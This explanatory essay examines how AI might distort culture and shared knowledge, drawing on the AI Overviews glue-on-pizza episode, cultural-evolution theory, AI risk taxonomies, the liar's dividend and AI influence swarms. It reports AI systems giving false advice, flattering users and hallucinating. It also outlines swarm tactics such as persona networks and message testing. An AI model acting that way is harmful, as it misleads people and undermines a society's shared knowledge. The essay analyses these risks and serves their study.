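# AI's Effects on Culture and Belief as a Societal Risk

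## What it means to say that AI distorts culture

Researchers who study cultural change define culture roughly as everything people learn from one another, including beliefs, values, practices, art and media. AI systems now take part in that learning by writing some of what people read, ranking much of the rest, and answering questions that people used to ask a teacher or look up in a book. The phrase "cultural distortion" covers the worry, held by a number of researchers and risk bodies, that this will change culture for the worse. They disagree about what would get worse. Some fear that AI may damage shared knowledge, some that it may reduce the variety of what people think and make, and some that culture may stop serving humans altogether. Others see AI as another cultural technology, like print.

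### The glue recipe

A small case from May 2024 contains most of the elements of cultural distortion by AI. That month Google gave all its users in the United States AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes and Google shows above the search results. (A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.) When people searched for help with cheese that slid off their pizza, AI Overviews suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a joke that a user of the forum site Reddit had posted eleven years earlier. In Business Insider's *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (2024), the journalist Katie Notopoulos reports that she then baked the pizza with two tablespoons of glue in about half a cup of sauce, that the cheese stayed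 on, and that she ate a few bites.

About three weeks later Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". According to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024), the overview still recommended glue, but now cited news stories about the first mistake. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, identified the cited story as Business Insider's. She compared the episode to a prank of the 2000s, in which people linked a phrase such as "miserable failure" to a politician's page until Google returned that page for the phrase. Unlike the pranksters, who had to work at it, the journalists kept the glue recipe in circulation by making fun of it.

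The evidence for this second round is thin. The Verge confirmed McMillen's result, but reporters at Fortune and Android Authority could not get the overview to appear, and 9to5Google concluded that Google had apparently disabled it.

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of a paper on gradual disempowerment (the idea that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states, without a sudden takeover), uses the case as an early example of a feedback loop. In Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, people amplify AI output, which then enters training data and shapes later AI output. The step through training data is probably wrong for this case. Google's May 2024 post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, describes a language model that works with the search index and shows only what top web results support. An article from late May that appeared as a source by mid-June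 almost certainly came through live search. Android Authority's reporters even got "an eighth of a cup" from a featured snippet, an older Google feature that highlights a passage from a web page without generative AI.

The observed loop was faster than the one Kulveit describes, and probably easier to break. Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews, including limits on using satire and forum posts as sources. By the end of 2025, Notopoulos herself wrote in Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025) that the feature had improved a lot and that she used it all the time.

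### Variants, and why some of them spread

The vocabulary for cases like this comes from the study of cultural evolution. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catch-phrase, a clothing fashion or a way of making pots. Many researchers prefer the plainer term "cultural variant". Dawkins saw memes as competing for human attention, since a brain can do only one or a few things at once, and for airtime, newspaper columns and library shelves. He named three qualities that help a meme last: how long its copies survive, how many copies people make, and how closely each copy matches the one before. The glue joke survived for eleven years, but hardly anyone copied it until a search feature showed it to a mass audience.

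A more careful version of the theory followed in the 1980s. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, judges that memetics never grew into a productive research programme and credits the modern field to the mathematical work of Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Kulveit draws on both Dawkins and Boyd and Richerson for three conditions under which anything evolves:

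- Variation. There are different versions, as there are many recipes for Black Forest cake (his example).
- Differential fitness. Some versions spread better than others, because they taste better, or use local ingredients, or nowadays because they photograph well.
- Transmission. The new copy resembles the old one closely enough for its advantages to carry over.

In the simplest case, a share *p* of cooks use recipe A and the rest use recipe B, and in each round people copy A at a rate *a* and B at a rate *b*. The new share of A is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). If A starts with 1% of cooks and people copy it one and a half times as readily as B, about 37% of cooks use it after ten rounds. Whether a recipe is good for the cook affects its spread only if it changes how often people copy it.

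Dawkins made the same point about religion. When he asked about a belief's survival value, he meant its value for the spread of the belief itself, not for the believer's genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) notes that science can be described as a struggle between selfish memes, but equally as scientists accepting some theories and rejecting others on the evidence. The metaphor alone therefore does not show that people have lost control of what they believe.

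Scholars also dispute the analogy between genetic and cultural inheritance. Genes are copied almost exactly, but ideas mostly aren't. Someone who eats a slice of Victoria sponge and then bakes one at home works out her own recipe or remembers one she already knew, rather than copying the original. Critics led by the anthropologist Dan Sperber conclude that ideas recur largely because people with similar minds and backgrounds rebuild them in similar ways. Others, such as Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, object that the evolutionary scheme leaves out power and history, which they think explain most cultural change.

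These objections damage the strong claim that culture consists of gene-like replicators, which few researchers in the field now hold. They do less damage to the weaker claim that the mix of variants in a population changes over time and that we can study why. Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed in a 1998 model that a population can keep its common ideas stable even when each learner copies badly, provided that people tend to copy the majority. The weaker claim is enough for asking how AI affects culture. It doesn't require the host, which stores variants and passes them on, to be human. Until recently the host always was human, since a book can hold a recipe for centuries but a person has to read it and tell someone.

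### How a language model learns, and how its output comes back

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, they train a network with a great many adjustable numbers on a very large body of text, which for some models had reached hundreds of billions of words by 2023. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. It usually does this by reducing a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* was a half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After enough rounds the network reproduces the patterns of its text, including jokes and prejudices, because the penalty measures fit to the text and has no separate term for truth.

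In a later stage, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. This makes the model more helpful, but can also reward answers that merely please.

The text for the first stage comes largely from the web, where people now publish a great deal of model output, mostly without a label. When developers next collect text, they collect some of that output too. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes it as inevitable that future models will train on such a mixture, and cites an estimate that machines had already helped write many supposedly human-written texts on crowd-sourcing platforms. This is the slow version of the loop, the one Kulveit had in mind. Unlike in the pizza case, a developer cannot simply drop a bad source from the results, because the source has already shaped the model.

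### What machines do in cultural evolution

Brinkmann and colleagues define "machine culture" as culture that machines mediate or generate. They mainly argue that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection, the three conditions of cultural evolution, all at once.

AI systems generate cultural variants. The best evidence is from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had trained partly by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. It played one move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players copied the program and also began to find moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made. The standard for judging this improvement was another program of the same family, which would be a worry in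 most fields but is less of one in Go because each game has a clear winner.

Language models, by contrast, mainly learn to reproduce what humans have written, though they can recombine it across more languages and disciplines than any one person could cover.

Machines also transmit culture. A language model stores cultural information, as a library does, but it can also respond to questions, as a teacher does. People have used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But the models perform poorly in languages with little training text, so Brinkmann and colleagues warn that a small community that uses one to tidy up its writing could lose some of what makes that writing distinctive.

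AI systems such as feeds, search engines and recommender systems also select much of what people come across. They therefore make up a growing part of the memetic environment, which is everything that determines which variants people meet, copy and drop. When Twitter (now X) began to suggest whom to follow, the accounts that were already the most popular gained a disproportionate share of new followers. Many companies tune these systems for engagement, which favours material that people find hard to ignore, such as threats and moral outrage. People also exert selection on AI systems when they choose between models, rate their answers, and sometimes mock a bad model so much that the company withdraws it.

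In the pizza case, a human supplied the variant, the machine selected and transmitted it, and other humans generated most of the publicity.

Definitions of culture differ on whether it can include what people learn from machines. Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from other members of their own species. Read strictly, this excludes what someone learns from a chatbot until that person passes it on to someone else. Brinkmann and colleagues write "other individuals" instead, which leaves room for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat the same models as both a way to measure a culture and a source of change in it. They expect this to make culture harder to forecast, because the models used to measure it are now part of it.

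### Distorted compared with what?

Saying that AI distorts culture implies an undistorted version to compare it with, and no such version exists. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that tools have always shaped culture, so it is difficult even to estimate what culture would look like without algorithms. Research on "filter bubbles" ran into this problem. Scholars first blamed the ranking systems and later had to admit how much users' own choices contributed. Even if researchers could identify exactly which changes AI had caused, they would still have to judge which of them were bad. Go players, for example, changed how they play because of a machine, and hardly anyone calls that a distortion.

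So calling a change a distortion requires a baseline, a standard for judging whether the change is a loss. Writers on the subject rely on three baselines, often without saying which one they mean.

- Accuracy. AI distorts culture if people end up with more false beliefs, or with worse means of telling true from false. The glue recipe fails as cooking advice on any reading. This baseline has little to say about tunes, manners or cakes, which are not true or false.
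- Variety. AI distorts culture if the range of ideas, styles and ways of life shrinks. By this standard the glue recipe was, if anything, a small gain.
- Benefit to humans, or control by them. AI distorts culture if the variants that spread no longer serve people, or if people can no longer steer what spreads. Kulveit observes that no cake recipe kills the cook, because recipes have always depended on living cooks to pass them on, and he expects that limit to weaken once machines can do the passing on. Benefit and control can come apart: people might like the culture that machines hand them and have no way left to change it.

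The same change can be an improvement by one baseline and a loss by another. Imagine a country where nearly everyone takes questions about health, history and politics to a single language model that is usually right. People's beliefs become more accurate than when they relied on rumour, but they also become less varied. Millions of people who used to hold different half-informed views now hold the same well-informed one, phrased the same way, and minority readings of history that were worth keeping disappear along with the rumours. If the company then personalises the model so that it leans towards what each user already thinks, variety across the country recovers but accuracy suffers. Brinkmann and colleagues warn against both a world of a few monolithic models and a "Tower of Babel" in which people no longer share a picture of the world, though they present these as possibilities rather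 than findings.

The third baseline, control, is independent of the other two. Whether either model serves its users well or badly, control depends on whether the people affected by its answers can get them changed. Simply asking for more variety doesn't help either, since Brinkmann and colleagues leave open how much variety a healthy culture needs.

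## Where catalogues of AI risk place cultural harm

Few catalogues of AI risk have an entry for culture. Most split cultural harm among headings such as misinformation, overreliance on AI and lost income for artists. This matters because companies and regulators use the catalogues as checklists. Even if a company makes someone responsible for testing the risk under each heading, it can more easily miss a harm spread across several headings than one with its own.

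### The pieces in the MIT repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain a database called the AI Risk Repository. For its latest version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifies them by cause and by type of harm. The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system went into use. The types of harm fall into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

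The seven domains contain 24 subdomains. In the definitions on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, most of what people mean by cultural harm falls into three of them, each in a different domain:

- Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality, under misinformation. Highly personalised false content creates "filter bubbles", people see only what matches their existing beliefs, and society loses a shared picture of reality.
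- Loss of human agency and autonomy, under human-computer interaction. People hand key decisions to AI systems, and may end up feeling powerless or losing the ability to think for themselves.
- Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, under socioeconomic harm. AI-generated art, writing and code compete with human work, people may come to value human skill less, and cultural experiences may become more alike.

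These correspond only roughly to the baselines of accuracy, control and variety. The definition of information pollution depends on personalisation, so it doesn't cover the imaginary country with a single, usually accurate model, even though minority readings of history disappear there. A coder would probably have to file that loss under the devaluation of human effort.

It would sit among mostly unrelated concerns there. Most of the subdomain's description in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, preprint revised 2025) concerns copyright, imitation of an artist's style and creators' income. The preprint gives a few sentences to homogenisation and a few to a separate worry, that companies will turn cultural goods into commodities and strip them of meaning. Its example of the second is an AI system that uses Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander artwork in its designs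 with no regard for what the symbols mean.

The subdomain on agency is mostly about individuals who let AI systems decide what they eat, how they spend their money or which career they choose. It also covers organisations that automate decisions to stay competitive. Kulveit worries about a different case, in which nobody delegates anything but the ideas that spread stop being good for people. The nearest wording in the taxonomy is in a subdomain on multi-agent risks, which the researchers added after the first version. It lists "selection pressures" among the things that can go wrong when AI systems interact. Only 7% of the frameworks in the 2026 version mention multi-agent risks.

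Some of the splitting comes from the method. The researchers acknowledge that many risks span several domains, but their coders put each one in the single most relevant category. A report of AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under either misinformation or malicious use. Little is lost when the risk is a leaked password, but with culture the connections between risks often matter most, as in the feedback loop through training data. Coders also left out about 13% of the risks they extracted, because the source gave too little detail or named something that did not count as a risk. They found one entry, "Damage to political and economic institutions", too broad to code.

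### How often the pieces appear

In August 2024 the repository covered 43 frameworks, and 12% of them (about five) mentioned pollution of the information ecosystem, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that this was among the things that surprised him (*MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The 2025 revision covers 65 frameworks and puts the share at 16% (about ten). If the coders did not reclassify the older documents, about five of the 22 newer ones mention the problem, which is a higher rate than before but still under a quarter.

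The other parts of cultural harm appear in more documents. In the same revision, 33% of documents mention loss of agency, 35% mention devaluation of human effort, and 37% mention false or misleading information. Of all the individual risks in the database, information pollution accounts for 1%, loss of agency for 3% and devaluation for 2%, or about 6% together, and a good part of that concerns jobs or personal independence rather than culture. By comparison, the single subdomain for systems that fail to work reliably, lack of capability or robustness, accounts for 9%.

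The 16% measures how often broad lists of AI risks include this one. The figures do not measure neglect by researchers, because the search covered only English-language documents that classify AI risks broadly and excluded any document about a single category of risk. Papers only about AI and shared knowledge would therefore not change the figures. The database also does not record how likely or severe a risk is, which is a question for expert surveys.

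Cultural harm appears even less in records of actual incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows reported incidents classified automatically under an earlier version of the same taxonomy. It lists 109 incidents under misinformation, 105 of them for false or misleading information. That leaves about four, out of nearly a thousand incidents in total, for the loss of consensus reality. I would not conclude much from this about how common the harm is.

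 An incident report needs an event, with a date and usually a victim, and a society can lose its common ground without producing either.

AI governance documents show a similar gap, but in a different subdomain. The MIT group and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to rate more than 1,000 of these documents against the taxonomy. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that economic and cultural devaluation was among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered, while information pollution was not. The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that such patterns may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, or whether legal tools for it already exist. It also warns that most of the documents come from the United States, largely from the federal government, and that the model tended to rate a topic as covered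 when a text merely used the language of governance.

### How earlier catalogues filed it

The split began in the catalogues on which the repository was built. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) described 21 risks in six areas, and a later version of its scheme became the starting point for the MIT domains. The paper discussed threats to epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, as a consequence of misinformation. It put damage to creative economies in an area that also covered automation and the environment. It listed under discrimination the concern that a model trained on text from one period may keep that period's norms in circulation after society has changed.

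*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) comes closer to giving culture its own category. Its list of eight hazards includes "eroded epistemics", the possibility that AI-driven persuasion and disinformation leave humanity less able to reason together. The list also includes enfeeblement, in which people lose skills and self-government as they delegate to machines, and value lock-in, in which powerful systems entrench the values of a small group. All three can occur without an AI system turning against its developers.

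A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) regrouped the risks by four sources: malicious use, competitive races, careless organisations and rogue AI systems. It moved most of the material on eroded knowledge into the section on malicious use, under persuasive AI, and treated enfeeblement as a result of competitive pressure to automate. The new scheme makes it easier to see whom to hold responsible, but someone who reads only the headings would assume that shared knowledge is damaged only when people misuse AI deliberately.

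*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks by accountability instead of by type of harm, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were acting together, and whether they meant it. One of its six types, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harms that no particular developer can be said to have caused. Another, wilful indifference, covers companies that know about a side effect and carry on. It lists such side effects as "pollution, resource depletion, mental illness, misinformation, or injustice", a passage that Slattery and colleagues quote in their description of competition between developers. On this view, misinformation is a by-product, like factory smoke. The comparison works well for spam and clickbait, which almost nobody wants, but less well for homogenisation, because each person who asks a model to polish a letter may be glad of the result.

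The clearest exception to the splitting is the harm taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues developed for AIAAIC, an independent project that collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. One of its nine top-level categories is "Societal and cultural" (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*). This category also includes harms to society at large, but people who want to report a cultural harm can find a category that names it. Autonomy and psychological harm are separate categories, so even this taxonomy separates the control baseline from the rest.

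### What governments and companies track

Current official documents mostly narrow the subject to manipulation, meaning attempts to change what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use. It covers weaker critical thinking and dependence on AI companions in a separate discussion of human autonomy, which it classes as a systemic risk. The report has no heading for loss of variety.

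The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The word "strategic" excludes influence that nobody planned. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. These could include cultural harm, but the code does not require developers to consider it.

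Company frameworks differ more from one another. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the category and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. By "severe" OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a large change in what people believe would have trouble meeting these criteria if it happened slowly.

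Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a form of misuse. The addition covers models that someone could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood. Slattery and colleagues cite policies from all three companies when they remark that developers' plans may address relatively few risks.

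Even companies that track persuasion test something narrower than effects on culture. An evaluator can measure whether a model changes a participant's mind in a conversation, but this reveals little about what happens when hundreds of millions of people consult similar models every day without being manipulated.

| Catalogue | Where it puts cultural harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Information pollution; loss of agency; devaluation of human effort | The links between the three; accurate answers that are the same for everyone |
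| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation; discrimination; damage to creative economies | A heading for culture as a whole |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Eroded epistemics; enfeeblement; value lock-in | A heading for loss of variety in art and style |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Persuasive AI, as malicious use; enfeeblement, as a result of competition | A heading for damage to knowledge that nobody intends |
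| Critch and Russell | Diffuse responsibility; side effects that developers ignore | A standard for which cultural changes are harmful |
| AIAAIC | Societal and cultural harm | Gradual change that no single incident reveals |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Manipulation, as malicious use; autonomy, as systemic risk | A heading for loss of variety |
| EU code of practice | Harmful manipulation | A named risk for influence that nobody planned |
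| OpenAI, April 2025 | No tracked category; usage rules cover persuasion | Harm that is slow and reversible |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, as misuse | Effects of ordinary use |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No commitment; a note on persuasion | Cultural harm in general |

### Misuse, accident and structure

Many of these schemes rest on a distinction between misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do harm, and accident, in which a system does harm that its makers and users did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this distinction focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes, where one person or machine goes wrong. They added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation and incentives so that harm follows even though each person behaves reasonably. One of their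 examples is the railways before the First World War. Railways let armies mobilise quickly, and on some accounts this pushed governments to act early for fear that a rival would act first, even though the railways were neither misused nor faulty.

Later schemes keep much the same division under slightly different names. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. The term "systemic" can be confusing because the EU uses it for large-scale risks from the most capable models, whatever their cause. The EU would therefore count a terrorist's use of a model to build a weapon as a systemic risk, while nearly all other schemes would call it misuse.

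Propaganda fits the idea of misuse fairly well. A government that floods a rival's social media with invented news has an aim, and investigators can look for the people behind it. Most of the cultural harm in the catalogues happens without anyone intending it, and the glue recipe spread that way too.

Cultural harm is also hard to classify as an accident, because it may occur without any malfunction. AI Overviews did malfunction when it recommended adding glue to pizza, and Google could fix it. But a model that gives everyone clear, polite and similar answers is doing what its developers built it to do. Any harm would appear only when many people use the model and their separate choices add up, so an engineer would find no fault in the model to fix.

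The causal half of the MIT taxonomy has the same difficulty. Coders must attribute each risk to a human, to an AI system or to "other", which includes harm that arises from interaction between the two. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of coded risks in "other" and observe that existing frameworks rarely theorise such interactions. In the AI Incident Database, only eight of 988 incidents are labelled "other". Once a harm is recorded as an incident, people or classifiers seem nearly always to attribute it to either a human or an AI system.

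Structural risk fits best of the three, and was arguably made for cases like this. It explains why a newspaper might publish AI-written articles that its own editors dislike, if its competitors do so and readers won't pay more for the alternative. But structural explanations normally take people's interests as given. In 1914, for example, governments wanted to survive, and railways changed what they had to do to survive. Culture includes what people want and the standards by which they judge an outcome. If AI changes those, people may come to approve of the new situation, and an analyst who asks only whether they are getting what they want will find nothing wrong.

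## The view that the harm is to shared knowledge

Many researchers who worry about AI and culture care more about whether a society can still find out what is true and act on it than about whether a particular person believes something false. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) describe this concern as one of epistemic security, which they say depends on averting threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information.

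GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a page from a media-development network, distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system through which a society knows things. The number of false stories in circulation therefore does not by itself determine whether a country is secure. Its people may have good ways of discarding them, and even if every published story were true, the country could be insecure because nobody believed the health ministry.

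Seger and colleagues blame both "adversaries", who interfere on purpose, and "blunderers", who do so by mistake. They add that people have too much information to notice what matters, that closed communities reject whatever challenges them, and that new technology makes it harder to judge a source. They published in October 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and AI is only one of the technologies they had in mind.

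Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (GCR) because societies need more of it than they used to. This is the most careful version of the view, as it doesn't claim that things are getting much worse. A country that copes with a given amount of rumour during a local flood may not cope with the same amount during a pandemic. The focus on need answers the objection that people have always lied, but it also makes the view harder to test, because someone has to estimate how much reliable information people will need in a future crisis.

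### Cheap to make, slow to check

In full, the argument has four steps.

1. AI makes it cheap to fabricate text, images, sound and video that look real.
2. Checking stays slow and costly, so the people who do it fall behind.
3. The public trusts every source less, or trusts the wrong ones.
4. Societies then fail to act together when they need to, for instance in a pandemic, in an election or in governing AI itself.

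*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between making claims and checking them an "epistemic flood". In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice told voters by phone to save their vote for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people and appeared to come from a local Democratic official, and tracing them took an investigation across several states. In March 2022, someone posted a fake video of President Zelenskyy calling for surrender. It was crude and soon exposed, but the Ukrainian government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. To correct such a claim, somebody has to find its many versions, trace their origins, write a reply and get it to the people who saw the claim.

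There is little doubt that fabrication has become cheap, but the evidence that checkers will fall behind is weaker. These cases show that a forgery can harm its victims far more than it costs its maker, but the Zelenskyy video did not fool people for long, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give no figure for New Hampshire voters who stayed at home. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that fact-checking, peer review and professional credentials will probably fail against sophisticated synthetic content, because they cannot match the speed at which AI produces it. That forecast assumes that checkers must deal with each item, but they may not have to if readers can recognise a few genuine sources and ignore the rest. Part of the delay is organisational. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) point out that no single institution in the UK is responsible for keeping reliable information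 visible and trusted when it matters most.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage even when they fool nobody. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once people know convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. They called this the "liar's dividend".

Politicians already try to discredit evidence by calling it fake. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives both examples and reports the main test of whether the tactic works. In its five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of four real political scandals,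 followed in some cases by an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. Some statements stressed that nobody can tell what is real any more, while others blamed the politician's opponents and invited supporters to rally.

Both kinds of statement raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one of the studies, 44% of readers said they would not support the politician, and a claim of misinformation cut this to between 32% and 34%. When people had watched a video of the scandal, the claims mostly failed to raise support. The claims did not lower trust in the media in general or consistently make people doubt the scandal. Fact-checking could also eliminate the gain in support.

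So the liar's dividend exists, but it doesn't quite work as Chesney and Citron feared. If people support the politician but their beliefs about what happened barely change, he has probably given them an excuse to support him rather than confused them. The false claims worked better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues say only that they worked at least as well as a plain denial, which politicians could use long before AI. The result for video is the most likely to become outdated, since viewers may have trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, and the experiments all took place before 2024.

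### What a swarm adds to a bot network

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that influence campaigns may soon no longer need a large staff. They begin with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation that ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these results partly to the limits of human staff, who are expensive, slow and unable to try many versions of a message.

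They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They work towards shared goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt as they go to what people and platforms respond to.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

An ordinary bot network repeats a message from many accounts on a schedule, so that the platform's algorithm ranks it as popular. Platforms catch such networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Each account in an AI swarm could have a plausible face, use local slang and post at irregular hours. The swarm could map a community's social network to find the people most open to its message, run millions of small tests to see which wording works, and stay for years.

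Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the main danger. People judge what is normal and true partly by what others seem to think, and this works well only if the others made up their minds separately. When they didn't, their combined judgment is less accurate, and statisticians have a formula for the loss. If *n* people estimate something equally well and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a thousand people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. A thousand personas run by one operator express at most one independent opinion, but a reader who doesn't know they share an operator will count them as a thousand.

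Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional and say that platform design and politics will affect them. Their strongest example of a tactic already in use is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few humans visit. They infer that the articles are meant for web crawlers, to get the network's stories into the training data of language models. That is a reasonable inference about the network's aim, but it doesn't show that the network has succeeded. The network is also a poor example of a swarm because it relies on plain duplication, which swarms are supposed to make unnecessary.

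Another possible explanation for the Russian result is that the posts reached mainly people who already agreed with them, in which case cheaper posts would change nothing either. Schroeder and colleagues reply that a swarm could find and enter new communities, and that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, though a laboratory effect may not carry over to a whole population. Swarms could also do harm without changing anyone's mind. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or an election official until she withdraws from public life, possibly before anyone has shown that the abuse is artificial.

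### Pollution without an enemy

Ordinary use can damage shared knowledge too. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms: AI persuades and manipulates people, people hand over their thinking to it, and its output feeds back into what people and other AI systems learn from. The last two don't require a manipulator, and the first also includes unintended harm from models that flatter their users. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) identifies another mechanism, hallucination, in which a language model states something false as if it were fact.

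*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how such errors could build on one another. One AI system reports some news, and others take in the report and spread it. In theory, an AI agent could also make a false belief look true, for instance by making trades that bear out a mistaken market forecast. The glue recipe is a small observed case of an error spreading between AI systems, though journalists did some of the spreading.

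Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example that involves no falsehood. A government agency invites comments on a proposed rule and verifies that each comment comes from a real person. Officials have learned to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once most people use a language model to write their letters, most letters are long and well argued, and officials can no longer tell who cares. The agency may also receive more letters than it can read. After the 2020 election, activists using no advanced tools sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many requests for public records that it had to move staff away from running elections.

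Deliberate manipulation and ordinary pollution need different remedies. Catching the operator of a swarm would not reduce the number of letters, and neither would making models more honest, though that would reduce hallucination. Careless errors, unlike manipulation, have no common aim, so they should partly cancel out. But when millions of people ask the same few models, the errors become correlated and stop cancelling out. The formula for a crowd's judgement applies to these honest users just as it does to fake ones.

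### From distrust to failed coordination

People who hold this view care about the earlier steps mainly because they can lead to the last one, in which a society fails to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging information disorder by its effect on coordination and response, not by the quantity of synthetic content. There is little evidence that AI has affected either coordination or response.

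In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) describes a bank run that experts imagined at a workshop in September 2025. A hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated stories about British banks. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and people take them as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and banking apps fail under the rush of withdrawals. When one bank asks the Treasury for help, everyone takes the request as confirmation.

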